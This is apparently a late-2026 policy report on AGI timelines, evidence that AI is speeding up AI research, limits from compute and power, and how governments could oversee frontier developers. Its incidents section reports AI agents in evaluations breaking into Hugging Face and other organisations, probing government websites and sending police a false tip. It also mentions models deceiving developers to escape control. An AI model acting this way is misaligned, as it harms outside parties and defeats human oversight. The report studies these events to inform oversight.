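| November | METR | The same, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| November | METR, as Bot Mutiny reports it | The same, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| November | Lifland and colleagues | The part of METR's estimate due to AI | 1.7 |
| November | Tadepalli | The same, allowing for more experiment compute | Less than half of the acceleration |

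METR's doubling compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace and includes changes from every cause, while the August report compared the company with a hypothetical version of itself without AI. On METR's figures, the second comparison gives about 1.7, which is also less than two. Timing explains some of the remaining difference, since a pace that reached double by October would not yet have been a sustained doubling in September.

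Whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a factor of two, therefore depends on the comparison. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it has, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low.

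The rejected papers are also compatible with a doubling. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions still play a small part. Researchers who choose good questions and discard bad results can benefit greatly from agents that would fail at the whole project alone. But METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

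The estimate contradicts the view that AI's effect on research was still small. thezvi recalls that Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. If METR is right about the doubling, AI's effect is still above the top of Greenblatt's range even after Tadepalli's adjustment.

A higher research speed does not overturn Cunningham and colleagues, because it shows that research labour has grown, but not that αθ is greater than β. AI could make research 1.7 times as fast and then no faster, if each further improvement in the models only offset the rising difficulty of finding the next one. Anthropic's pace would have to keep rising through 2027, by more than its spending on compute explains, to show that the loop sustains itself. METR reports no strong diminishing returns so far, but one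 year of data from one company is too little to rule them out, and OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

Some of the general speed-up also has a simpler explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method like this can raise the pace for a few years without any feedback loop.

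### Money, chips and power to the end of 2028

METR saw no evidence that shortages of training compute, experiment compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis of these limits from the public version. The 12 months end in the autumn of 2027, so a forecast for the end of 2028 has to cover more than another year.

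A feedback loop makes compute more valuable. With the weights Tadepalli uses, a tenfold increase in research labour with no extra experiment compute makes software progress 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast, while a tenfold increase in both makes it ten times as fast. The chips used for experiments are also needed to train new models and serve paying customers.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. If a dollar buys about 40% more computing power each year, which is a rough guess from past trends, these companies are adding

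1.77 × 1.4 ≈ 2.5 times

as much compute this year as last. That is a huge increase, but it falls short of the fourfold yearly growth in training compute that forecasts from early 2025 took as their starting point. Developers can make up the difference for a while by giving training a larger share of their chips or by running each training job for longer. To keep investment growing at 77% a year, the four companies would have to spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $2.3 trillion in 2028. The second figure is about 7% of what the American economy now produces in a year.

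Chip production is growing very fast. Fortune reported that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to late July 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. Memory is scarcer. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory that AI chips need, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its 2026 output. A chip factory takes two or three years to build and equip, so most chips developers use in 2028 will come from plants that already exist or are under construction.

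Electricity may be a tighter limit than chips. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his main problem was a lack of sites with power, which could leave him with chips he couldn't plug in. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, as the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026. If training compute grew fourfold a year and chips became 40% more efficient each year, the power for the largest training run would grow 4 / 1.4, or about 2.9, times a year. At that rate, if a run used all of Colossus 2's power today, the largest run two years later would need about 7.7 gigawatts, roughly the output of seven or eight large nuclear reactors. Developers can split a run between several sites, but they would still need that much power in total.

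The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" for a different reason. He argues that developers have been using up a cheap source of gains. Much recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, which began as a tiny part of the cost of training a model. When it was 1% of the cost, a developer could do ten times as much of it and raise the total cost by only 9%. Once it is half the cost, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

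Reinforcement learning also gives poor returns on compute. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that it needed about 10,000 times as much compute to produce a gain that a model could get from 100 times as much thinking per question. But longer thinking adds to the cost of every use of the model.

Progress in 2026 was faster than Ord's essays might have suggested, but he forecasts a slowdown only from 2027. METR has better evidence for the coming year, because it saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning, while Ord worked from published charts. His argument is stronger for 2028, when developers will have fewer chips left to move from other uses into training. A feedback loop that still needs rapid growth in compute therefore has its best chance of producing AGI in 2027 or early 2028. After that, if compute grows more slowly, automated researchers will have to find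 better methods faster than those methods get harder to find.

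## How to prepare when the date is uncertain

A government can prepare for AGI without deciding when it will arrive. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it is unlikely, because it is plausible and would do enormous damage. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating early AGI the same way. Negele and colleagues, who think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or sooner, want European governments to treat that as a serious planning scenario. Planners still have to decide how much to spend, on what, and when to start.

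### The argument from unequal costs

If AGI arrives early and a government is unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while officials improvise rules. If the government prepares in the 2020s and AGI arrives in 2050, it will have spent money early on testing laboratories, skilled staff and monitoring that it can use anyway. Being unprepared looks much worse, so many people conclude that governments should plan for an early date.

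The argument is easier to test with numbers. Suppose a measure costs C and would avoid a loss of L if AGI comes by 2028, and the chance of that is p. The measure pays for itself if

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If a measure would prevent a loss of 20 should general intelligence arrive by 2028, it is worth taking at a cost of 1 when the chance of arrival is above 5%, and at a cost of 10 only when the chance is above 50%. Forecasts for 2028 range from under 5% to over 50%, so the expensive measure makes sense only to people who think arrival by then is more likely than not, while the cheaper one makes sense to almost everyone. The case for the cheaper measure is stronger if it has other uses. For example, if a testing team that costs 1 recovers 0.6 of that by finding faults in today's models, its net cost is 0.4 and the threshold falls to 2%.

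These numbers are invented, and critics of the argument say that real ones would look worse. Money and staff used to prepare for AGI can't go to present problems or useful applications of AI. Rules made too early can also do damage that doesn't show up in a budget. Large firms can afford lawyers and audits that a start-up can't, and restrictions can discourage open models, defensive uses of AI and research. Sarma and colleagues point out that such costs are easy to underweight because they are diffuse and come late. If a rule that costs 1 on paper really costs 5, its threshold rises from 5% to 25%.

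The argument can also justify almost any spending. If the loss is 2,000 instead of 20, the measure that costs 10 is worth buying whenever the chance of the event is above 0.5%. Some people would put no upper limit on the loss from human extinction. A fixed budget gives some protection against this. If two measures guard against the same event, and one avoids a loss of 20 per unit spent and the other only 2, the government should buy the better one first, whatever the chance of the event.

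Kapoor and Narayanan reject basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophes have neither a record nor a precise model. They add that nobody knows whether some policies would reduce the danger or increase it. They want governments to choose policies that people with very different values can accept, and that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

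*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, accepts that the chance of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than that of a nuclear war, but treats this as mostly a difference of degree. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, yet few people would tell a government to stop planning for one. Both sides have a point, but about different measures. A rough probability is good enough for a measure that is worthwhile even if the chance of catastrophe is only 2% or 5%, but not for one that is worthwhile only at 50%, or for a restriction that might make matters worse.

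### Lead time

Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it work. A measure that takes two years to build will be ready by the end of 2028 only if work starts now, in December 2026. If AGI arrives during 2028 and the loss of 20 would follow in 2029, a government that starts now can avoid the loss, but one that waits a year for better evidence will finish in December 2029, after most of the damage. If the damage began as soon as the system existed, a two-year measure started now would be too late, and only faster measures would help.

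A government can reduce this risk by doing the cheap early stages first. Take the measure that costs 10, and suppose the chance of AGI by 2028 is 20%. The expected saving is 0.20 × 20 = 4, so building the whole thing now is a bad bargain. But suppose the first year, which goes on drafting the law and hiring staff, costs only 1. Suppose too that by the end of that year the evidence will have moved the chance either to 80%, with a probability of one in four, or to zero. The government then spends the remaining 9 only if the chance has risen, and its expected gain is

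0.25 × (0.80 × 20 − 9) − 1 = 0.75

The first stage is worth doing even though the complete measure isn't. Real evidence will never be this clear, but the example shows why it can make sense for a government to draft a law it hopes never to pass.

There is little evidence on how long preparations take. Sarma and colleagues say that expanding unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs takes years of legislative and administrative work. They say much the same of research programmes and computing centres, but give no figures. They concede that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. They advise beginning immediately and giving priority to whatever a government can do quickly.

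Negele and colleagues mainly recommend that the president of the European Commission should commission an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled partly on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. If the report took a year and its measures took two more, work begun today would produce results at the end of 2029. A report is a reasonable first step for someone who expects AGI in the 2030s, but to prepare for AGI in 2028, Europe would have to start on some measures before the report was finished.

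### Which measures depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues argue that some measures are worth having whether AGI comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a method unlike today's. These include technical experts in government, the ability to test advanced models, a system for tracking what AI can do, and forums where countries can coordinate. Other measures, they say, depend on the date. Strict safety requirements in the near future make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is not.

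The measures worth having on any timeline have unusually broad support. In Asterisk's joint essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known believers in fast and slow change agree that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models during and after training, and that the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also want governments to build technical expertise and watch for rapid progress that a company keeps secret, and they think today's AI should not control critical systems. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2030 at the time, and he has since moved it earlier, but these recommendations don't depend on his forecast.

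*Radical Optionality*, a set of proposals for keeping governments' options open, includes several of the same measures. It also proposes regulatory definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. These would be useful on any timeline, since a law written to cover the dangerous models of 2026 may not cover those of 2028.

For timing, Sarma and colleagues propose a different rule for each area of policy:

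- **Security and safety** should follow demonstrated capability. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern once it exists, even if nobody can buy it.
- **Innovation policy**, such as support for research and training, should run continuously, because stopping and starting with each new forecast wastes money.
- **Economic adjustment** should follow observed effects, such as job losses or falling wages, but the machinery for it has to exist beforehand.

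The security rule lets a government wait for a test result before imposing restrictions, but the government has to prepare for the testing in advance. It can't find out what an unreleased model can do unless it already has testers, secure facilities and access to the developer. Sarma and colleagues therefore want security policy to assume the earliest plausible dates.

Their rule for innovation is less neutral than it looks, because they assume throughout that the United States should stay ahead in AI. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would not accept continuous support for innovation on every timeline.

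The rule for jobs depends on disruption taking years, which would give officials time to see it and respond. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, retraining might fail because there would be few comparable jobs to retrain for. A government could prepare for both slow and fast disruption by passing a law now that starts payments automatically when unemployment rises by a set amount. The law would cost little in benefits if the disruption never came.

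The RAND report discloses that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of it. This matters less for a framework, which readers can judge for themselves, than it would for new data. Still, models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote the first draft of advice on how governments should prepare for what those companies are building.

### Triggers

A trigger is an event that a government decides in advance will prompt it to review or change policy. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers that should make officials reconsider any assumption that AGI is far off: AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Whether either has happened depends on how a government words the trigger.

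| Trigger | Possible test | Latest evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiweek software projects | AI completes some whose results a computer can check | Claude's C compiler | Yes |
| Multiweek software projects | AI succeeds half the time on test tasks of two weeks or more | About one week, autumn 2026 | No, but perhaps in early 2027 |
| Multiweek software projects | AI succeeds 80% of the time on such tasks | 3.1 hours, spring 2026 | No |
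| Over half of AI research | Share of code that AI writes | Over 80% at Anthropic, May 2026 | Yes |
| Over half of AI research | Share of research work that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Not by August |
| Over half of AI research | Share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents finish alone | 35% at OpenAI, October 2026 | No |

Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer figure for the share of work Claude leads. Extending its February and August figures in a straight line gives 50% in about February 2027, while an S-shaped curve gives October 2026. By that test, the trigger for AI research may be weeks away or may already have been reached.

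Other evidence suggests that AI can sometimes handle a whole project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes an April experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. After a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, they had closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The comparison favors the agents, which had perhaps ten times as many working hours, and progress on this problem could be scored. Still, the experiment is closer to "automating research" than a count of lines of code is.

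Half may also be too high a threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October, two months after Claude led only about a quarter of the work. A government that waited for half could learn of an acceleration after much of it had happened.

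Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against treating such events as triggers for a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations, beaten tests that were supposed to last for years and gained users quickly, and none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. They think indicators are useful for regular assessment and as a shared vocabulary, but that yearly assessments would be too slow if powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s.

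In 2026, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos model and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model because it feared cyberattacks. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, the ban reversed a position less than two weeks old. This suggests that governments can act within days when a danger is specific and close, but can also act erratically if they have no procedure ready. Lawfare recommends using the time before the next such model to hire technical staff, build defences against misuse and standardise the testing of open-source models.

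A trigger that requires a decision without setting it in advance would avoid both problems. When AI met the agreed test, a named official would have perhaps a month to publish the evidence and explain whether policy should change. Ministers could still decide to do nothing, but they would have to make that decision publicly.

### Resilience instead of planning around AGI

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather not organise policy around AGI at all. They recommend resilience, which means taking action before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They group the measures in four categories:

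1. Protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
2. Build the capacity to respond, through research on risks, technical expertise in government and transparency from developers.
3. Set up direct defences, including early warning systems, incident reporting and help for defenders who want to use AI.
4. Spread AI more widely, through competition, open models and several regulators in place of one.

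They call the first three categories "no regret" policies because these help whatever AI becomes. Spreading AI, by contrast, would help if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* opposes nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who has powerful AI. It contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, the main techniques are public, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to control open models, then ordinary access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. If one stolen or cheaply trained model got past the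 controls, a country that had relied on them would have few other defenses.

In their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the precedents are mixed, since Americans accepted wider surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. They also explain that resilience gets so little money because it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order.

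AI Futures Project argues that people should not treat uncertainty about a danger as evidence of safety. In early March 2020, some commentators expected a pandemic because coronavirus cases were growing, while others thought that prediction required too many unproven assumptions. Waiting for proof would have meant acting too late. The group adds that preparation makes sense even if the danger is decades away, and that governments now wish their predecessors had acted earlier on antibiotic resistance and housing supply.

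The pandemic is a convenient example because everyone knows how it ended. The group mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a case that came to nothing. The pandemic analogy is also a better argument against doing nothing than against resilience, which would have helped in 2020 too. A stronger objection to resilience is that AI may pursue goals its developers never intended. Defences against criminals depend on the defender's own AI being trustworthy. If the attacker's and the defender's systems both pursue unintended goals, giving more people access to AI doesn't help.

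Even so, the group estimates that it agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan on about three-quarters of policy. They disagree mainly about how widely to distribute powerful models and when to restrict them.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* proposes a compromise on restriction, which is to use the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which to build defences against abilities that criminals will soon have. Lawfare makes a similar case for letting defenders use a powerful model first. AI finds software flaws faster than people can safely repair them, and a careless repair can do great damage, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an earlier paper, also treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what models can do. A RAND paper argues that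 resilience also has a competitive benefit, because a country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still gain more from it than the winner if it handles the accidents and disruption better.

However, widely available models lag only a short time behind the best ones. If the lag is six months and a defence takes two years to build, work on the defence has to start 18 months before the dangerous ability first appears. Building resilience therefore also requires forecasts, though forecasts of particular abilities are more useful for this than a date for AGI.

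### Plans for three dates

The table applies these arguments to three assumptions about when AGI arrives. Model testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in the "start now" column under all three, so a government can begin them without deciding which assumption is right. The arrival date matters most for strict limits on developers and for programmes that take a long time to produce benefits.

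| If AGI arrives | Start now | Can wait | Would be wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | Testing of models before release and during internal deployment; incident reporting and whistleblower protection; emergency procedures; draft laws for limits on developers and for income support; any essential two-year project | Detailed rules for individual industries; permanent new institutions, if temporary teams can do the work | Programmes with no results before the 2030s, such as new degree courses; reviews that report once a year |
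| In the 2030s | The same testing, reporting and protection; a permanent technical staff; machinery for income support and retraining; international forums; long-term safety research | Strict limits on developers, until tests show a danger; large-scale retraining, until jobs disappear | Emergency restrictions that block useful products for years; crash programmes built around the models of 2026 |
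| After 2040 | A smaller version of the same testing, reporting and protection; defences against present misuse; basic research; rules that officials can update | Most economic adjustment; licences for developers; most AGI-specific institutions | Large reserves of money or equipment for AGI; retraining for jobs that AI hasn't affected; laws that fix today's technical definitions |

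## Oversight of AI developers: what a 2028 date requires and what exists

If AGI arrives in 2028, governments will have to oversee it with the laws and staff they have by then. It therefore matters a great deal whether oversight of developers starts in 2027 or 2029.

Oversight involves five functions. The table shows estimates of what each would take in a country with six frontier developers, with lead time counted from the day a law or budget passes.

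| Function | Staff | Access and powers | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what developers have built and use internally | About 15 analysts | Monthly figures on models, compute and automated research, and a right to check them | 6 to 12 months |
| Testing models independently | 100 or more, mostly specialists | Models with their safeguards switched off, secure facilities, and time before the company starts using the model | 1 to 2 years |
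| Protecting model weights | A small team of inspectors, besides the developers' own security staff | Inspections and simulated attacks | 1 year for basic protection, several for protection against hostile states |
| Investigating incidents | About a dozen investigators | Activity logs, interviews with staff, and the right to publish | About 1 year |
| Halting training or deployment | A few officials and lawyers | A statute, and a way to check that a company has stopped | 1 to 2 years |

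The first staff number assumes two and a half people at each company, the size of METR's team at Anthropic. The other staff numbers are looser guesses. Recent laws are a guide to the lead times. California's law on frontier models took effect about three months after the governor signed it, New York's will have taken about a year, and most of Illinois's will take 18 months. The European Union (EU) allowed two years between the date its AI Act entered into force and the date it could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. If the United States passed a federal law in mid-2027 with the same delay as Illinois's, the law would take effect at the very end of 2028.

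### Rules on the calendar to the end of 2028

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's SB 53: published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| Autumn 2026 | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405, on checking the people who audit AI |
| 31 December 2026 | White House accord: companies form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor |
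| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act; in Illinois, disclosure statements and a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk |
| 31 January 2027 | White House accord: minimum standards for internal controls, and a target date for board committees to meet |
| About 1 February 2027 | A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, reports on AI's risks and opportunities |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit |
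| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's SB 315: safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower channels and yearly independent audits |
| 2 August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI in July 2026. The delay has a limited effect on frontier developers because those duties concern how people use AI, and separate rules cover the companies that build general-purpose models.

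Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers, but under the dates given in the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a company could finish its first audit as late as December 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues think is likely, it will exist before most of the law applies.

All three states regulate models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that a handful of models pass that threshold today and analysts expect about 30 by 2027. The laws apply to any developer whose models are available in those states, so a company couldn't avoid them by moving its office.

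Better algorithms will weaken this threshold, however. If they keep making each unit of compute go three times as far every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need

10²⁶ / (3 × 3) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

by the end of 2028. A developer could then match today's regulated models while staying well below the states' threshold. It would still just exceed the EU's, which is 10²⁵. Hassabis avoids the problem in his proposal for a standards body by defining frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of tests.

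### What developers have built and use themselves

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled depended on three models that the public couldn't use. An official who followed only the company's products could easily have missed the change. By 2028 a company might use a superhuman AI researcher for months before selling any product based on it.

Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant warning sign of a sudden jump in ability. They want developers to measure it in a standard format, because outsiders who infer it from indirect signs will be much less accurate. But each company has a reason not to go first, since the figures might help a rival or attract regulators. A law requiring all of them to start at the same time would solve that problem.

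Some reporting on internal use already exists. Under California's law, large developers send the state's emergency agency summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. Illinois has a similar rule, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) reports that from 2028, a developer there must also explain how it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company and how it manages the risk that the model gets around human oversight.

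These summaries contain the company's own judgement of its risks. An agency that wanted to know whether AI was speeding up research would need the underlying numbers, such as how much of the work AI leads and how much compute goes to experiments. The EU's powers don't fill this gap, because the AI Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that US Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

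Whistleblower protection is an inexpensive way to learn about risks that the forms don't cover. Officials can only ask about risks they have thought of, but an employee may notice a new one.

### Testing before use

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, sets up voluntary government testing of the most capable models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure:

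1. National security agencies build a secret test of what models can do in cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold.
3. The government asks developers for access to those models for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

The same official sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Adding them would take much less time than building a new institution.

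The secret test covers only cyberattacks, and thirty days is too short for Legg's check for minimal AGI, which would take months. A test before release also comes too late to prevent harm from a model the developer has already been using internally. The administration finished the details of its testing framework in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

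The main civilian testing centre is weak. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its safety reports. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including computing and secure offices, $10 million pays for 25 people.

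Even a well-funded centre would have trouble testing agents. Sayash Kapoor told the news agency that there is still no standard way to test them. Older methods check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Testers therefore need the full record of what an agent did and time to read it.

Hassabis has proposed the most complete plan for testing. He wants an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms pay for and a federal agency supervises. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and write secret ones that developers couldn't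 train on. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

This would be a great improvement, but Hassabis ties the review to release, so, like the executive order, it would not cover a model while a company uses it internally before release. Congress could fix this by starting the review when internal use begins. The plan also needs two stages, a voluntary trial and then a law, and there is barely time for both by 2028 unless Congress drafts the law during the trial.

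### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and has access to its records, staff and unreleased models. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators in September 2026, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedding evaluators is the quickest way to learn more about how developers use their models internally, because it needs no new law and the evaluation groups already exist.

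A small METR team learned things in 11 weeks at Anthropic that the public could not have worked out from the company's products, but Anthropic then redacted part of the team's findings. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can also limit evaluators' access or stop using them altogether. Evaluators who depend on an invitation have to weigh every harsh finding against the risk of not being invited back.

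A law could keep the advantages and remove that pressure. It could give evaluators a fixed term, let them report serious dangers to a government agency without the company's permission, and make the company explain any redaction to that agency.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The one-page text describes four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises:

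- controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the text suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

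CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January. The deadlines are admirably quick, but oddly, each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it is due to have any standards for the auditor to check.

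Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. But the question is a good one, because the accord's four layers don't define what makes an auditor competent or independent. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are meant to address this by creating a state process for validating AI auditors. Illinois's law also sets standards for auditors' expertise and bars financial conflicts of interest.

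The accord also carries antitrust risk, because the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards, and competitors who agree on how to run their businesses may be breaking the law. Plaintiffs have already sued over what they describe as coordination to slow AI development. A statute that required the companies to cooperate on safety could remove this risk.

### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back. If the model can do AI research, the thief can use it for that too. Theft therefore becomes more damaging as models approach general intelligence. The strongest defences against it also take the longest to build.

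Some defences are simple. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The time needed to copy them out of a data centre is

1.6 × 10¹³ bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

on a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company limits the machines that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes 18.5 days. Customers would hardly notice, since a model's answers are mostly short pieces of text, but the security team would have much longer to spot a theft in progress. This does not help against an employee who can walk out with a storage device or change the limit.

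In 2024, RAND researchers proposed five security levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. The highest levels require specially designed hardware, strict isolation and careful vetting of staff. A company that begins this work in 2027 may not finish by the end of 2028.

The law currently requires fairly little security for model weights. The EU's rules require adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Illinois will require developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by outsiders and staff, but only from 2028. The auditor will check whether the company followed its plan, but the plan may be too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service. The accord's four layers do not mention weights. Oversight still lacks a team of government specialists who try to break into companies' systems, with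 the companies' agreement, and report what they find.

Stronger security also makes outside testing harder, because each evaluator with access to a model is another person a thief could bribe or deceive. Evaluators can do much of their work on the company's own machines, where they can question and modify a model without being able to copy it.

### Incidents and who noticed them

In an attack lasting from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR later reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

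On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April. In September it disclosed a fourth case, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. At Anthropic, about three months passed between the earliest breach and disclosure. Both companies deserve some credit for publishing what they found, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. But both were slow to notice what their agents were doing, and a legal deadline for reports does little to make developers notice sooner. Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72 hours start only when the developer has good reason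 to believe that an incident has happened, so OpenAI could have met that deadline by reporting on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.

The definition of a reportable incident may also be too narrow. According to Hunton, it includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control "outside a controlled test". Both companies' breaches began in evaluations, so a lawyer could argue that they are exempt, although a test that reaches someone else's computers is not really controlled. Smaller failures fall below any such threshold. Associated Press mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Many such cases together might reveal a common fault that one alone would not.

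Aviation has a better system. American crash investigators, who are separate from the agency that writes the rules, can examine the wreckage and records and publish the cause. Pilots can report near misses confidentially. Nobody has an equivalent role for AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation, and Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. But the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive business practices, so it may never establish why the agents behaved as they did. Members of the House of Representatives have formed a group that plans to assess the causes of failures through its contacts in industry and intelligence, but this is much worse than having a right to see the logs.

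An investigation unit is the easiest of the five functions to have working by 2028. It needs few people, and the companies have shown they can produce the records.

### Authority to halt

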